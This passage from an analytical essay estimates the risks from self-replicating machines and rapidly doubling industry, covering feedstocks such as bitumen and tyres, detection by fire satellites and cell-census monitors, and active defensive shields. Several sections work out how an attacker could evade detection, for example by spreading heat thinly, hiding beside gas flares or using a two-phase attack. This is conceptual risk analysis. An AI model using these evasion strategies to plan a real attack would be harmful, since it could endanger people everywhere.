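Some materials would run short before the growth ended. Known reserves of caesium, which this type of perovskite contains, would run out before the panels reached 100 TW, and copper reserves would run out soon after 1 PW. Binder expects designers to find a replacement for caesium, and aluminium can replace copper in many uses. Heat would be a smaller problem, because the ground already absorbs most of the sunlight that the panels would use.

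Long before the eighth doubling, the panels would compete with plants for land. At 100 TW they would cover 2.5 million square kilometres, slightly more than Algeria, and at 6 PW they would cover every forest and field. Life on land would die even if no machine consumed it. Drexler's warning about artificial plants crowding out real ones therefore does not depend on molecular machinery, since ordinary industry could do the same if it kept doubling unchecked.

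### Could the rest of industry keep up?

The range of ten days to a month is a limit on how fast the power supply can grow, and a whole economy would probably grow more slowly. Even if energy cost nothing, the 2017 methods would allow a growth rate of only about 1.5 a year, a doubling every five or six months, because machine tools and steel would hold it back. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but vehicles, robots and chips might. To double in weeks, an attacker would have to redesign all these industries as thoroughly as Binder redesigned the solar panel, and nobody has yet shown on paper that this would work.

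Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* were most worried about chips. One argued that extra spending might not be enough to expand such a complex industry quickly, and that the shortage might appear only after several doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, so an economy could make up for slow construction by building more chip plants at once. In his tables, computing hardware repays its cost in about ten days, which supports his reply. But such averages can hide a shortage of one specialised tool, and he acknowledged that he had not examined the industry in detail. Another reader suggested expanding production of older types of chip, which do not need the most advanced printing machines. That seems a reasonable option for an attacker who can accept less efficient computers.

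Delays do far more harm to a fast economy than to a slow one. If machines would grow at a rate a without delay, but each new one starts work only after a time L, their actual growth rate is

λ = a·exp(−λL)

A three-month delay hardly matters to an economy that could grow at a rate of 1 per year, since it would still grow at 0.82. The same delay would cut the growth rate of Binder's solar grid from 35 per year to about 6.6, so the grid would double every 38 days instead of every seven. His short doubling times therefore depend on robots that can build most factories in two or three weeks. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which Binder cites as an example of very fast construction, took 168 days.

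Vasco Grilo, who shared Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, warns against high confidence in the forecasts because they extend models far beyond the conditions in which they have been tested. The conditional claim has more support, since the economists Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could fully automate production and so copy themselves.

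A state building up for war does not need customers, so limited consumer demand gives less reason to doubt that it could expand production quickly. A reader of the series raised this common doubt by asking who would buy a car every other day, since companies normally produce only what customers want.

### Roads, tyres and cable insulation as food

An attacker might not need to outgrow the enemy's industry if its machines could consume it. Simple machines that eat a single material, which Freitas ranked as the greatest near-term risk, would suit this attack. The best materials for them to eat would be rich in energy and would help them spread. His classic example is tyre rubber and road tar, since cars, lorries and aircraft would carry the machines between stretches of tarmac. He also lists cotton and polyester cloth, the insulation on electric wires, and paper money.

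Freitas estimates that the world's roads contain about 3 × 10¹³ kg of asphalt, or 0.6 per cent of his figure for all living things. Some 10 billion tyres, in use or thrown away, add another 0.003 per cent, at about 15 kg each. The road figure greatly overstates how much the machines could consume. Spread over the length of road he assumes, it is more than a tonne per metre, which is about the weight of all the paving on a two-lane road if the paving is seven centimetres thick. Only about 5 per cent of paving is bitumen, the black tar that burns, and the rest is stone and sand.

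The next table compares common materials as fuel, with wood for reference. The values for plastic, rubber and bitumen are typical heats of combustion. The values for steel and aluminium are the minimum energy needed to extract the metals from ore, which they release when they combine with oxygen again. The last column shows how much of each material would supply 100 MJ, the waste heat that Freitas assumes for each kilogram of new machines.

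| Material | Energy released (MJ/kg) | Amount that supplies 100 MJ |
|---|---|---|
| Polyethylene, the commonest plastic | 46 | 2 kg |
| Bitumen | 40 | 2.5 kg |
| Tyres | 32 | 3 kg |
| Aluminium | 29 | 3.5 kg |
| Wood | 19 | 5 kg |
| Steel | 7 | 15 kg |
| Road paving, 5 per cent bitumen | 2 | 50 kg |
| Concrete | 0 | None would be enough |

Plastic is a better feedstock than wood because it holds more energy and is mostly carbon, which diamond-like machines need. If building the machines takes 100 MJ/kg, a kilogram of polyethylene could become about 350 grams of them, with the rest burned as fuel. Aluminium is a good fuel, but machines would have to keep stripping off its thin protective layer of oxide to reach fresh metal. Steel is a poor fuel. Concrete yields no energy because its elements have already combined with oxygen, so machines that lived on it would need sunlight, like grey lichen.

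Concrete is the largest part of what people have built, at nearly half the weight. Elhacham and colleagues, in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (2020), estimated that buildings, roads, machines and other objects in use weighed about 1.1 trillion tonnes in 2020. Concrete, gravel and bricks made up almost nine-tenths of that, while metals came to about 39 billion tonnes and asphalt to 65 billion, twice Freitas's figure. The total was growing by about 30 billion tonnes a year, which would bring it to about 1.3 trillion tonnes in late 2026.

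Replicators could use only a small part of the industrial base as fuel. Asphalt contains about 3 billion tonnes of bitumen, and people have made more than 8 billion tonnes of plastic, much of which they have already burned or buried. Even if all that plastic were still available, the bitumen, plastic and metal together would release roughly 8 × 10²⁰ joules, about 4 per cent of the energy in living matter. Coal and oil would add to this, but Freitas doubts that replicators could grow much on oil deep underground, where there is no oxygen to burn it.

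The world's industry could supply material for far fewer machines than its forests could. But an attacker could disable most of an industrial economy by destroying a very small part of its mass. Machines that consumed only bitumen would reduce roads to loose stones, and machines that consumed only cable insulation could shut down a power grid without touching its copper or steel.

Replicators would eat these solids more slowly than their copying speed suggests, because they could feed only where air reaches them. Heat would also slow them. A square metre of paving seven centimetres thick contains about 8 kg of bitumen, and machines that used it at 100 MJ/kg would release about 240 MJ. A road kept just below the boiling point of water would take about a week to lose that heat, or less in wind. Some bacteria and fungi digest bitumen, rubber or certain plastics, but so slowly that roads and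 tyres last for years, and nobody has shown that a machine could do it in a week.

### Eaten or outproduced?

A machine that ate tyres or bitumen, if someone could build one, would probably be a faster threat than factories that copied themselves. One gram of such machines, doubling every day, would use up all the world's tyres in about 45 days and the bitumen in its roads in about 50, not counting the time needed to travel and shed heat. An attacker whose factories began with one per cent of a rival's output would need six or seven doublings to catch up, even if the rival's output did not grow. That would take about three and a half months if each doubling took 16 days, or nearly eight years if each took the 14 months that Binder calculates for present methods. Either way, the attacker would first have to spend several years converting its economy. But against factories that doubled every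 16 days, the machines would be faster only if they doubled about every two days or less.

Being outproduced is the more likely threat, and probably the earlier one. Binder's slower estimates use processes that companies already run, so they mainly require AI and robots good enough to replace human workers. The ten-day to one-month range also requires new solar cells and a redesign of many other industries. A machine that eats roads requires chemistry that nobody has demonstrated outside living cells, and its copying speed is a guess. Davidson and Hadshar also expect automated factories to come before nanotechnology, and those factories would make it much easier to build and test new kinds of replicator. But a doubling industry is hard to hide because it needs ever more land, ore and power lines, while a gram of tyre-eating machines could start unnoticed in a rubbish dump.

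## Could an attack be detected in time?

Defenders could detect a growing colony of replicators mainly by measuring its waste heat from satellites, or by inspecting enough cells, soil and seawater to find the machines themselves. Freitas relied on heat for early warning, and on direct inspection, or census sampling, to catch attacks too slow to produce much heat. Even if either method detected an attack early, defenders might still have too little time to respond.

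### Heat and the time it leaves

A kilogram of replicators gives off heat at a rate equal to the energy dissipated per kilogram divided by the replication time τ. At 100 MJ/kg and a τ of 100 seconds, the rate is one megawatt (MW), as much as 500 electric kettles. With a τ of one day, it is only 1.2 kilowatts.

Suppose that a satellite notices any spot that gives off 10 MW. It would notice the fast colony at 10 kg and the slow one at nearly 9 tonnes. The time left before waste heat limits growth worldwide is then

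warning = τ · ln(P_limit / P_seen)

where P_seen is the 10 MW and P_limit is the most waste heat the Earth can shed, about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts at the 27°C of the seven-month scenario. The ratio is five billion and its natural logarithm is about 22, so the warning is 22 replication times. Dissipation drops out of the formula, because a more efficient colony is heavier both when the satellite notices it and when it reaches the limit.

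| | τ = 100 seconds | τ = 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Mass when the satellite notices it | 10 kg | 8.6 tonnes |
| Time left before the heat limit | 37 minutes | 22 days |
| Time gained with a sensor 20 times as sensitive | 5 minutes | 3 days |
| Growth between satellite passes 20 minutes apart | 160,000-fold | 1.4 per cent |

Faster replicators are quicker to detect, as Freitas argued, but they leave less time to respond. The satellite detects the faster colony at 10 kg, which gives the defenders about 40 minutes. It doesn't detect the slower one until 9 tonnes, but the defenders then still have three weeks. Better sensors would add little time, since even a twentyfold improvement gains only three replication times.

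The 40-minute figure ignores travel time. A colony that started at one place and spread at 10 metres a second would be at most 22 km further out by then, so it would still be a local disaster. To threaten the whole planet that quickly, the attacker would need many release sites, and the colony at each one could grow to 10 kg before a satellite detected it. With 90,000 sites, the number at which travel and copying take equally long, the colonies would together weigh 900 tonnes when they became visible, leaving about 18 minutes.

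### What fire satellites can see

Ten megawatts is a reasonable middle value for the detection limit of the satellites that now watch for wildfires. Sofiev and Kouznetsov (2026), in *Observation operator and detection limits for MODIS and VIIRS Fire Radiative Power*, worked out the power at which an instrument misses about half of fires. For MODIS, the older instrument, this limit is 3.7 MW directly below the satellite on a clear night and about 40 MW at the edge of its view by day. VIIRS can reliably detect 0.5 MW at night. These figures count only heat that leaves as radiation, so a colony that lost much of its heat to wind or evaporation would have to be larger before a satellite could detect it.

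Freitas recommended geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and so can watch the same half of the Earth constantly. They are less sensitive because they are much further away. Sofiev and Kouznetsov report a detection limit of 40 to 100 MW for the European instrument SEVIRI. But a newer geostationary imager scans its whole hemisphere every 10 minutes, according to CIRA, an atmospheric research institute at Colorado State University, while VIIRS covers the globe only a few times a day.

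Newer satellites combine some of the strengths of both. Earth Fire Alliance (2026), a non-profit group, has three FireSat satellites in orbit that can detect fires as small as five metres by five. At 525°C, such a fire would radiate about 0.6 MW. The group plans to have more than 50 satellites by 2030 and cover the whole planet every 20 minutes, according to Inland News Today's *California launches wildfire-detection satellites to spot blazes from space* (2026). That would be more than frequent enough for a colony with a τ of one day. For a τ of 100 seconds, the 20-minute gap would cancel most of the gain in sensitivity, and FireSat would on average be only slightly quicker than a geostationary imager that could detect nothing below 60 MW but scanned twice as often.

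Clouds can also block detection, especially where biomass is most plentiful. Sofiev and Kouznetsov estimate that MODIS detects 78 per cent of powerful fires worldwide and VIIRS 88 per cent, but in some equatorial areas the figures fall below 30 and 40 per cent respectively. Geostationary satellites do better because they keep the same area in view and can detect a fire when the clouds part. In one study of the Brazilian Amazon, clouds hid only 11 per cent of fires from them.

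Someone would also have to distinguish a young colony from other hot spots. The MODIS data that Sofiev and Kouznetsov analysed contain about 90 million hot-spot detections over 23 years, or more than 10,000 a day. The colony's growth might distinguish it, but only if the satellite observed it again soon enough.

### The planet's energy balance

Satellites can also measure the heat of the Earth as a whole, far better than Freitas assumed when he supposed a stealthy attacker could warm the planet by 4°C. That much warming takes about 19 watts of waste heat per square metre in his model and 13.5 in Balbi and Lingam's.

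Instruments in NASA's CERES project compare the sunlight that the Earth absorbs with the heat it sends back to space. Loeb (2026), in *State of CERES*, puts the average difference over the ten years to February 2026 at 1.25 watts per square metre, up from 0.53 in the first decade of the century. At a workshop in March 2026, researchers concluded that the difference had grown by 0.3 to 0.5 watts per decade between 2005 and 2024, according to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Why is Earth’s Energy Imbalance Growing?*

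The instruments are much better at measuring changes than absolute amounts. NASA's *CERES_EBAF_Ed4.2 and Ed4.2.1 Data Quality Summary* (2025) gives an unadjusted imbalance of about 4.3 watts per square metre, whereas measurements of ocean warming imply about 0.7. But an extra 13 or 19 watts would stand out despite an error of that size. It would also have the opposite sign to ordinary global warming, because waste heat eventually makes the Earth send out more heat than it receives, while greenhouse gases make it send out less.

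A stealthy attacker would therefore have to go much more slowly than Freitas calculated. By his figures, keeping the waste heat below one watt per square metre would lengthen the last doubling from 20 months to about 31 years. With the smaller census figure for the carbon in living matter, the whole conversion at 100 MJ/kg would still take over three years, compared with three months at 4°C of warming. Measuring the energy balance would not give useful warning of a fast attack, because the data come as monthly averages and a colony with a τ of one day would pass one watt per square metre only four or five days before it reached the heat limit. The measurements may also end, since Loeb notes that nobody has planned any after Libera, an instrument due for launch in 2027.

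### Inspecting every cell

Census sampling means searching for the machines themselves. Freitas imagined a fleet of microscopic monitors that would enter every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. He estimated that there are 3 × 10²⁶ such cells, so the fleet would have to inspect 10¹⁹ of them every second. At 100 seconds per cell, that would take 10²¹ monitors. They would fill about 1,000 cubic metres, less than half an Olympic swimming pool, and use 10 gigawatts, or 0.05 per cent of the world's present power use.

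For example, he imagines a milligram of hostile machines in a large redwood and calculates that the fleet would find them in a tenth of a second. But a milligram of one-micrometre machines is already hundreds of millions of copies. A more useful measure is the number of copies that exist when a monitor first encounters one.

If the census takes a time T to visit everything once, each copy runs a risk of 1/T per second of meeting a monitor. With n copies, there are n/T meetings per second. Because the population grows exponentially, most of the meetings happen within the latest replication time, and the expected total so far is about nτ/T. It reaches one when

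n ≈ T / τ

A year is 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so a replicator with a τ of 100 seconds would have made about 300,000 copies by the first meeting. If they were of the smallest design, they would weigh half a nanogram in total. The meeting would come about 20 minutes after release and 50 minutes before the colony reached 10 kg, which a satellite could notice. With a τ of one day, there would be only 365 copies at the first meeting, and the defenders would detect the colony six weeks earlier than they could by sensing its heat.

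Monitors would often fail to recognise what they met. If they succeed with probability p, the number of copies at discovery rises to T/(pτ), and the delay is τ · ln(1/p):

| Share of meetings in which the monitor recognises the target | Copies at discovery, τ = 100 seconds | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| All | 300,000 | none |
| 1 in 10 | 3 million | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 30 million | 8 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 300 billion | 23 minutes |

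Even a very unreliable census would therefore detect a colony sooner than a satellite would, provided that its failures are random. If the attacker's design fools every monitor in the same way, p is zero and the monitors will never recognise the colony, however large it grows. The census depends on whether its monitors can recognise a machine that their designers have never seen, and we cannot determine that with this kind of calculation.

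By the same arithmetic, Freitas's fleet is much larger than early warning requires. A fleet a millionth of the size would fill one litre and use 10 kilowatts, yet it would delay discovery of the 100-second replicator by only 23 minutes, when the whole population would still weigh just half a milligram. Daily visits would take 365 times as many monitors as Freitas's fleet and nearly a fifth of the world's power, but would bring discovery forward by only 10 minutes. Even small delays in inspection and reporting would matter, because the population nearly triples during a single 100-second inspection.

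A person needs closer monitoring than a tree, because a small dose can kill. Freitas considers machines that drill through flesh, powered by fuel they carry. He estimates that about 40 grams of them could kill an adult in one second, but one milligram would need 60 years, because halving the dose quadruples the time. Machines that carried poison could kill with far less, so even a milligram may not be safe. He proposes putting 10¹¹ monitors in each body, enough to check every cell once a day. Eight billion people would need 8 × 10²⁰ monitors, almost as many as he needs for all the world's plants and animals.

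Nobody can build such a monitor. Finney called the fleet one of the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and thought that before anyone could deploy it, "gray goo could have wiped out the world ten times over". Biologists survey soil and seawater by sequencing the DNA in samples. That might reveal an engineered microbe, but it would miss a machine without DNA.

### A sea full of harmless particles

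Freitas's fleet inspects only plants and animals, but a replicator could also be in mud, dust or seawater, hidden among natural objects of about its own size. Freitas collected counts of these false targets, and the table applies his 100 seconds per inspection to them. The totals are rough, and the soil total leaves out mineral grains.

| Where | False targets per cubic metre | Total | Power for a yearly census |
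|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 cm of soil | 3 × 10¹³ microbes | 2 × 10²⁶ | 8 GW |
| Air, at the density of quiet countryside | 2 × 10⁷ dust grains | 9 × 10²⁵ | 3 GW |
| Sea, particles of 0.2 to 0.3 micrometres | 10¹³ bacteria and colloids | 1.5 × 10³¹ | 500,000 GW |

A census of soil or air would need a fleet no larger than the one for plants and animals. A yearly census of the air would find grey dust, the airborne replicator, about seven hours after release, when there were some 11,000 grains. The defenders would then have about 41 hours before the sky went dark, instead of the three and a half hours they would get from measuring sunlight.

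A complete census of the sea is impractical because it would use more than twenty times the world's present power. It would still miss the smallest replicators, which are about the size of colloids (tiny suspended particles) 0.1 micrometres across. Colloids of that size are 70 times as numerous as the particles the census would check. But the defenders would not need to check every particle. Checking one in a million each year would take half a gigawatt, and they could expect to find a replicator with a τ of 30 days when there were about 12 million copies. At the size Freitas assumes for grey plankton, these copies would together weigh less than a tenth of a milligram.

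False alarms are a harder problem than the size of the fleet. The monitors in plants and animals make 10¹⁹ inspections a second, so if one inspection in a trillion gave a false alarm, there would be ten million false alarms every second. Limiting them to one a day would require an error rate of about one in 10²⁴, which no single test is likely to achieve. Requiring positive results from two independent tests, each wrong once in a trillion times, would be enough, but an unusual natural virus might trigger both.

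Defenders could tell a real colony from false alarms by location, because false alarms would be scattered while a colony would set off more and more alarms in the same place. The tenth discovery should come only about 2.3 replication times after the first, so waiting for it would take about four minutes if τ is 100 seconds and a little over two days if τ is one day. A colony spread thinly over the whole world would not form a cluster, so defenders would have to notice the same unfamiliar object turning up everywhere.

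### Slow, scattered and lukewarm

An attacker who knows how the sensors work can design around them. The simplest way to hide from a heat sensor is to keep the machines warm instead of hot. Fire satellites detect spots that contrast with their surroundings. Spreading 10 MW over a square kilometre adds only 10 watts per square metre, which warms the ground by about 2°C at most, less than the temperature variation across an ordinary landscape. In the daytime images from Earth Fire Alliance, bare fields and pavement look brighter than woodland because they are warmer.

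A hot colony could escape notice by growing next to a known heat source. CIRA's *VIIRS Active Fire Quick Guide* (2022) mentions that the fire data include labels for persistent heat sources such as gas flares. These labels help firefighters ignore the flares, which would also help an attacker hide a colony beside one. Freitas foresaw this kind of disguise and recommended checking for it with images at many wavelengths and measurements of greenhouse gases. The gas measurements would help because machines that burned biomass could hide their heat more easily than their carbon dioxide.

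An attacker could evade detection even more effectively by building slowly and spreading the machines across many sites. Suppose the attacker wants 8,000 tonnes of machines, one gram for every person on Earth, and keeps each site below 10 MW. The table assumes 100 MJ/kg and a total starting mass of one gram. Its last column gives the number of copies at which a yearly census of every possible hiding place would first find the machines.

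| τ | Sites needed to stay unseen | Time to grow | Copies when a census finds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 800,000 | 38 minutes | 300,000 |
| 1,000 seconds | 80,000 | 6 hours | 30,000 |
| 1 day | 930 | 23 days | 365 |
| 30 days | 31 | 2 years | 12 |

A patient attacker with a τ of 30 days could therefore grow enough machines to threaten everyone at 31 sites, and no fire satellite would ever raise the alarm. At 10 MJ/kg, four sites would do. Slow machines have the opposite problem with a census, because each copy exists for longer before it makes another and so is more likely to meet a monitor. (A gram of the smallest machines is already about 6 × 10¹⁴ copies, so a census would find this particular attack almost as soon as it began.)

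Dispersal does not help an attacker evade a census either, since the monitors are equally likely to find a copy wherever it is. Nor does seeding, in which the attacker spreads small or dormant machines over many sites before the attack begins. Satellites cannot find a dormant machine because it gives off no heat. But if an attacker hid a million of them in places that the census visits once a year, the monitors should find the first within about half a minute.

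### Kurzweil's two-phase attack

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, combined these methods in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the first phase of the attack he describes, the replicators spend several weeks spreading through the world's living matter while using only one carbon atom in every 10¹⁵. In the second, each multiplies where it is, so travel no longer slows them down. About 50 doublings would increase the population by a factor of 10¹⁵, and he estimates that they would take about 90 minutes, or 108 seconds each.

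This makes heat sensing almost useless. One part in 10¹⁵ of the carbon in living matter is about half a kilogram, or 3 × 10¹⁷ of the smallest machines, spread over the planet. Even if they were all copying themselves at full speed, together they would give off about a third of a megawatt, which is less than VIIRS could detect even if all the heat came from a single spot.

The satellites would do little better in the second phase. If the machines were spread evenly over the land, each square kilometre would give off 10 MW after about 58 minutes. The ground would be slightly warm everywhere, with no hot spots to compare with their surroundings, and the heat limit would be less than 10 minutes away. (Kurzweil's 90 minutes leaves out that limit, which would stretch the last dozen or so doublings to weeks.)

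A working census would find the machines long before the second phase. If the first phase began with a single machine and took three weeks, τ would be about half a day. Monitors that visited every cell once a year would then first find a machine on the fourth day, when there were around 700 copies. Even if they recognised only one target in a million, they would find one on the eleventh day, ten days before the second phase. By the end of the three weeks, monitors would be meeting machines ten billion times a second.

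The attacker's best option would be to hide the machines where the monitors do not go. Freitas's fleet inspects the insides of cells, so a machine that waited on bark or in leaf litter would go undetected until it moved. The attacker could also finish the first phase before the fleet existed. Once the monitors started work, they would soon find the seeds, so an attacker who saw the fleet being built would have a reason to strike before it was ready.

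## Could defensive machines contain the attack?

Once an alarm goes off, an active shield's machines (its defenders) have to identify the attackers, reach them, disable them faster than they multiply, and hunt down any that escape. The shield would do all this automatically, because people are too slow. If the attackers have a replication time τ of 100 seconds, an outbreak grows twentyfold while an official spends five minutes checking the report.

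### From alarm to kill

A shield could recognise enemies by the features of known weapons, but a new weapon may have none of them. Freitas and Merkle cite a journalist's account of virus writers who send each new program to antivirus companies so that the companies can recognise it if somebody releases it, but a state preparing an attack would not send its weapon to the defenders.

Another way is to give every friendly machine credentials and treat any machine without them as hostile. In *The Superswarm Option*, an appendix to one of his thrillers, the novelist John Robert Marlow (2004) imagined defenders that cover the globe and constantly transmit an all-clear signal. If the signal weakens anywhere, the neighbouring defenders attack. Destroying defenders before they can report, or jamming them, would therefore trigger the response. An enemy might still imitate the signal, so Marlow adds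 encryption, a count of how many transmitters each area should have, and scouts that must physically travel to changing locations to report.

Forest fires and floods would also stop defenders from signalling, so this system would probably produce many false alarms. Credentials help only after a defender has distinguished a machine from a bacterium, which has no credentials but which the defender must leave alone. Freitas lists friend-or-foe recognition among the subjects for a long-term research programme but does not offer a solution.

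Disabling an attacker should be easier than recognising it. A defender could hold the attacker still, break one essential part or wrap it in fine mesh, all without taking it apart. Freitas expects any of these to use far less energy than the attacker would have used to copy itself, so a successful defence would reduce the total waste heat. Fire could also destroy diamond machines, since diamond burns in air at about 600 to 800°C, but it would not destroy sapphire ones. Marlow considered nuclear weapons but thought they would usually arrive too late and that the blast could spread surviving machines.

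Those survivors make cleanup the most demanding part of the defence. Destroying a fraction f of an outbreak sets it back by only τ · ln(1/(1 − f)). If τ is 100 seconds, destroying 99.9 per cent of the machines delays the outbreak by less than 12 minutes. If the defenders missed even one machine of the smallest design, its descendants would weigh 10 kg after 72 minutes, enough for a fire satellite to detect. The defenders would have to keep searching long after the outbreak seemed to be over.

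### How many defenders are enough?

A deliberate attack has a build phase, in which the machines multiply in hiding, and a destroy phase, in which they stop multiplying and do damage. Freitas argues that defenders with equally good technology have three advantages during the build phase. They can make overwhelming numbers of machines and position them in advance. They are more efficient, because an attacker has to replicate while hiding or fighting, whereas a defender only has to attack. They also have leverage, because wrecking a complex machine usually takes less material, energy, time and skill than building one, as when a small missile sinks a large ship.

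The ship example overstates how decisive leverage is, because a navy needs years to replace a ship, while the attacking machines could replace a lost one in 100 seconds at no cost to their owner. Containing the attack depends on destroying machines faster than the remaining ones can build more.

Suppose that a defender takes a time t_destroy to find and disable one attacker of its own weight. Each second, the defenders then remove M_defenders/t_destroy kilograms of attackers, while the attackers add M_attackers/τ. The outbreak stops growing if the defenders remove at least as much as the attackers add:

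M_defenders ≥ (t_destroy/τ) · M_attackers

Freitas states this condition for defenders that do not replicate, and says only that t_destroy is usually much shorter than τ. If t_destroy is 10 seconds and τ is 100 seconds, one kilogram of defenders can hold 10 kg of attackers. Unchecked, those attackers would weigh 5 × 10¹⁰ kg about 37 minutes later, the point at which waste heat limits them in his seven-month scenario. Holding them would then take five million tonnes of defenders, nearly 60 times the weight of the fleet he proposed against grey dust, including its net. The requirement would stop rising there because the attackers' growth would become linear.

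A small difference in the mass of defenders can decide whether they contain the outbreak. With twice the required mass, they would eliminate it in 69 seconds, and with 10 per cent more than required, in four minutes. If their mass were 10 per cent too low, the outbreak would grow tenfold in seven and a half minutes.

These figures are optimistic because defenders may be much heavier than their targets. The net-carrying defenders Freitas designed weigh about 1,200 times as much as his smallest replicator. If they had to catch such replicators one at a time, holding 10 kg of them would take 1.2 tonnes of defenders instead of one kilogram. Catching many at once would reduce the mass needed.

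The formula also treats t_destroy as fixed, but it rises as attackers become scarce. In a crowded colony, a defender meets its next target almost immediately, but when few attackers are left, it spends nearly all its time searching. If the defenders take longer than τ to search the whole infested area, the average attacker copies itself before anything catches it, and the outbreak grows again. Freitas's worldwide fleet of monitors takes a year to visit every plant and animal cell. To visit every cell within 100 seconds, the whole fleet would have to gather in an area about 22 km across. Against attackers with a τ of one day, the fleet could cover an area larger than Germany.

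### Getting there in time

While defenders travel a distance d at a speed v, an outbreak with replication time τ grows by a factor of exp(d/(vτ)). At 10 metres a second, which is about as fast as a microscopic machine could fly, a journey of 10 km takes 1,000 seconds. That is ten replication times for the fast attacker, so an outbreak that weighed 10 kg at the alarm would grow 22,000-fold, to about 220 tonnes, before the defenders arrived.

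The table applies this to a shield that covers all the world's land. The defenders set off when an outbreak reaches 10 kg. Each one weighs the same as a target and needs 10 seconds per target. Every depot holds just enough defenders to stop the growth when they arrive.

| Greatest distance from a depot | Growth during the journey | Defenders in each depot | Number of depots | Total mass of defenders |
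|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 2.7-fold | 2.7 kg | 75 million | 200,000 tonnes |
| 2 km | 7.4-fold | 7.4 kg | 19 million | 140,000 tonnes |
| 5 km | 150-fold | 150 kg | 3 million | 440,000 tonnes |
| 10 km | 22,000-fold | 22 tonnes | 750,000 | 16 million tonnes |

Spacing therefore matters more than total mass. The total is proportional to exp(d/(vτ))/d², which is smallest when d = 2vτ, or 2 km here. Moving the depots further apart reduces the number needed, but each must hold so much more stock that the total soon becomes far larger.

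The last row slightly overstates the problem, because the attackers' own heat would begin to slow them. If 220 tonnes of them were spread over everything within 10 km, they would release about 700 watts per square metre, enough to heat the ground to around the boiling point of water. By then, however, it would be too late to save the place where the outbreak began, and the defenders would be protecting the surrounding region.

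Faster transport would help a lot. Freitas notes that microscopic flyers could in principle join into larger craft and reach 100 to 1,000 metres a second. He was describing attackers, but defenders could do the same or travel by aircraft. At 250 metres a second, the best distance rises to 50 km, and about 30,000 bases with a total of 220 tonnes of defenders would cover the land. If each aircraft took five minutes to take off, the mass of defenders needed would rise to 4,400 tonnes.

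Earlier detection also lets defenders start from farther away. A working census of cells would find the fast replicator about 50 minutes before a satellite could, enough time for a defender to travel 30 km at 10 metres a second.

Slow attackers are far easier to reach in time. If τ is one day, the best distance is about 1,700 km even for defenders that drift at 10 metres a second, and about 25 depots with a few kilograms each would be enough. The main difficulty is noticing the attackers.

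### When the attackers stop copying

Freitas concedes that once the destroy phase begins, only preparation "remains fully effective". The attackers no longer use resources to copy themselves, so the defenders lose most of their advantage in efficiency. Leverage now favours the attackers, because they are the ones destroying complicated things, such as human bodies, that are hard to build.

The holding condition no longer matters either, since the attackers have stopped multiplying. Even a small force of defenders would eventually destroy them all, but the victims might die first. Freitas's formula for machines that drill through flesh implies that a one-gram dose would kill an adult in about half an hour. The monitors he proposes for each person need a day to visit every cell. Visiting every cell within half an hour would take about 50 times as many monitors, or roughly a teaspoonful in every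 body. Fewer might be enough if they could signal to one another and gather where the damage was, as white blood cells do.

Reinforcements from a depot would be of little use here, even if they arrived in minutes, because they would still have to get into eight billion people. Freitas therefore thinks it best to catch the attackers while they are still building, and wants extensive surveillance.

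### Defenders that copy themselves

Non-replicating defenders are a fixed stock that somebody has to build, position and maintain. Freitas prefers them because they add little risk of their own. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* argues that a shield will ultimately have to replicate to keep up with increasingly sophisticated attackers, but factories could produce better defenders that cannot copy themselves. Marlow gives a stronger reason for replication. If there are too few defenders near an outbreak and the rest are too far away to help, only copying can produce more where they are needed.

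A lead in numbers may not last if the attackers copy themselves faster, and they well might, since they can do without the equipment for recognising friends. Suppose that the defenders start with L times the attackers' mass and both sides multiply freely. After a time t, the ratio between them is L · exp(t/τ_d − t/τ_a), where τ_d and τ_a are the replication times of the defenders and the attackers. The lead is gone when this ratio reaches one:

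t = ln L / (1/τ_a − 1/τ_d)

For example, a thousandfold lead lasts 69 minutes if τ_a is 100 seconds and τ_d is 120 seconds. The table gives other cases with the same attackers.

| Defenders' replication time | Thousandfold lead lasts | Millionfold lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 110 seconds | 2.1 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 120 seconds | 69 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| 200 seconds | 23 minutes | 46 minutes |
| They cannot replicate | 12 minutes | 23 minutes |

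The formula doesn't account for any machines being destroyed, so these are the times the defenders have to find and engage the attackers. Replication greatly extends that time if the defenders copy themselves almost as fast as the attackers, but only doubles it if they take twice as long. A millionfold lead in numbers lasts only twice as long as a thousandfold one, so shortening the defenders' copying time, τ_d, may be a better use of effort than building a larger stock.

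Defenders could catch up with the attackers by copying themselves faster, but perhaps not soon enough. If they started with 1/22,000 of the attackers' mass and had a τ of 80 seconds, they would need 67 minutes to match it. Attackers with a starting mass of 220 tonnes could reach the global heat limit in about 20 minutes if they had spread widely enough.

Replicating defenders also need material and energy. Marlow would have them build copies first from dismantled attackers and then from nearby lifeless material, which would deny that material to the attackers. But rock and soil minerals hold very little energy, so defenders that had to multiply in minutes would probably need to consume leaves and wood as well. They would then give off as much heat per copy as the attackers, and the reduction in heat that Freitas expects from the defence would disappear. Even if they won by outgrowing the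 attackers, they could ruin much of the forest they were meant to protect.

### Superb defenders and crude attackers

Finney objected that Freitas had matched superb defenders against attackers less efficient than green plants. He also objected that the paper treats detection as the hard part and killing as fairly easy, contrary to the usual view. People normally argue that attackers have the advantage because they can destroy anything, whereas defenders have to preserve what they protect. In Freitas's scenario, the attackers struggle to survive, while the defenders can destroy an infested area if they have to.

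The mismatch in efficiency matters less than it seems, because satellites give as much warning of an efficient attacker as of a wasteful one. Copying speed matters much more. Crude attackers that take a day to copy themselves would leave time for a crude defence using a few depots, ordinary aircraft and perhaps fire. The objection is strongest for attackers with a τ of 100 seconds. Stopping them would require defenders within a couple of kilometres or fast aircraft on constant alert, and a designer able to build such attackers would be unlikely to make them worse than plants in other ways.

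Faster engineering is one way the defenders could become much better than the attacker. Drexler expected the leading power to have automated engineering systems that work a million times faster than people, so one year of using them would give its shield the equivalent of a million years of engineering. This helps only if the attacker does not have similar systems.

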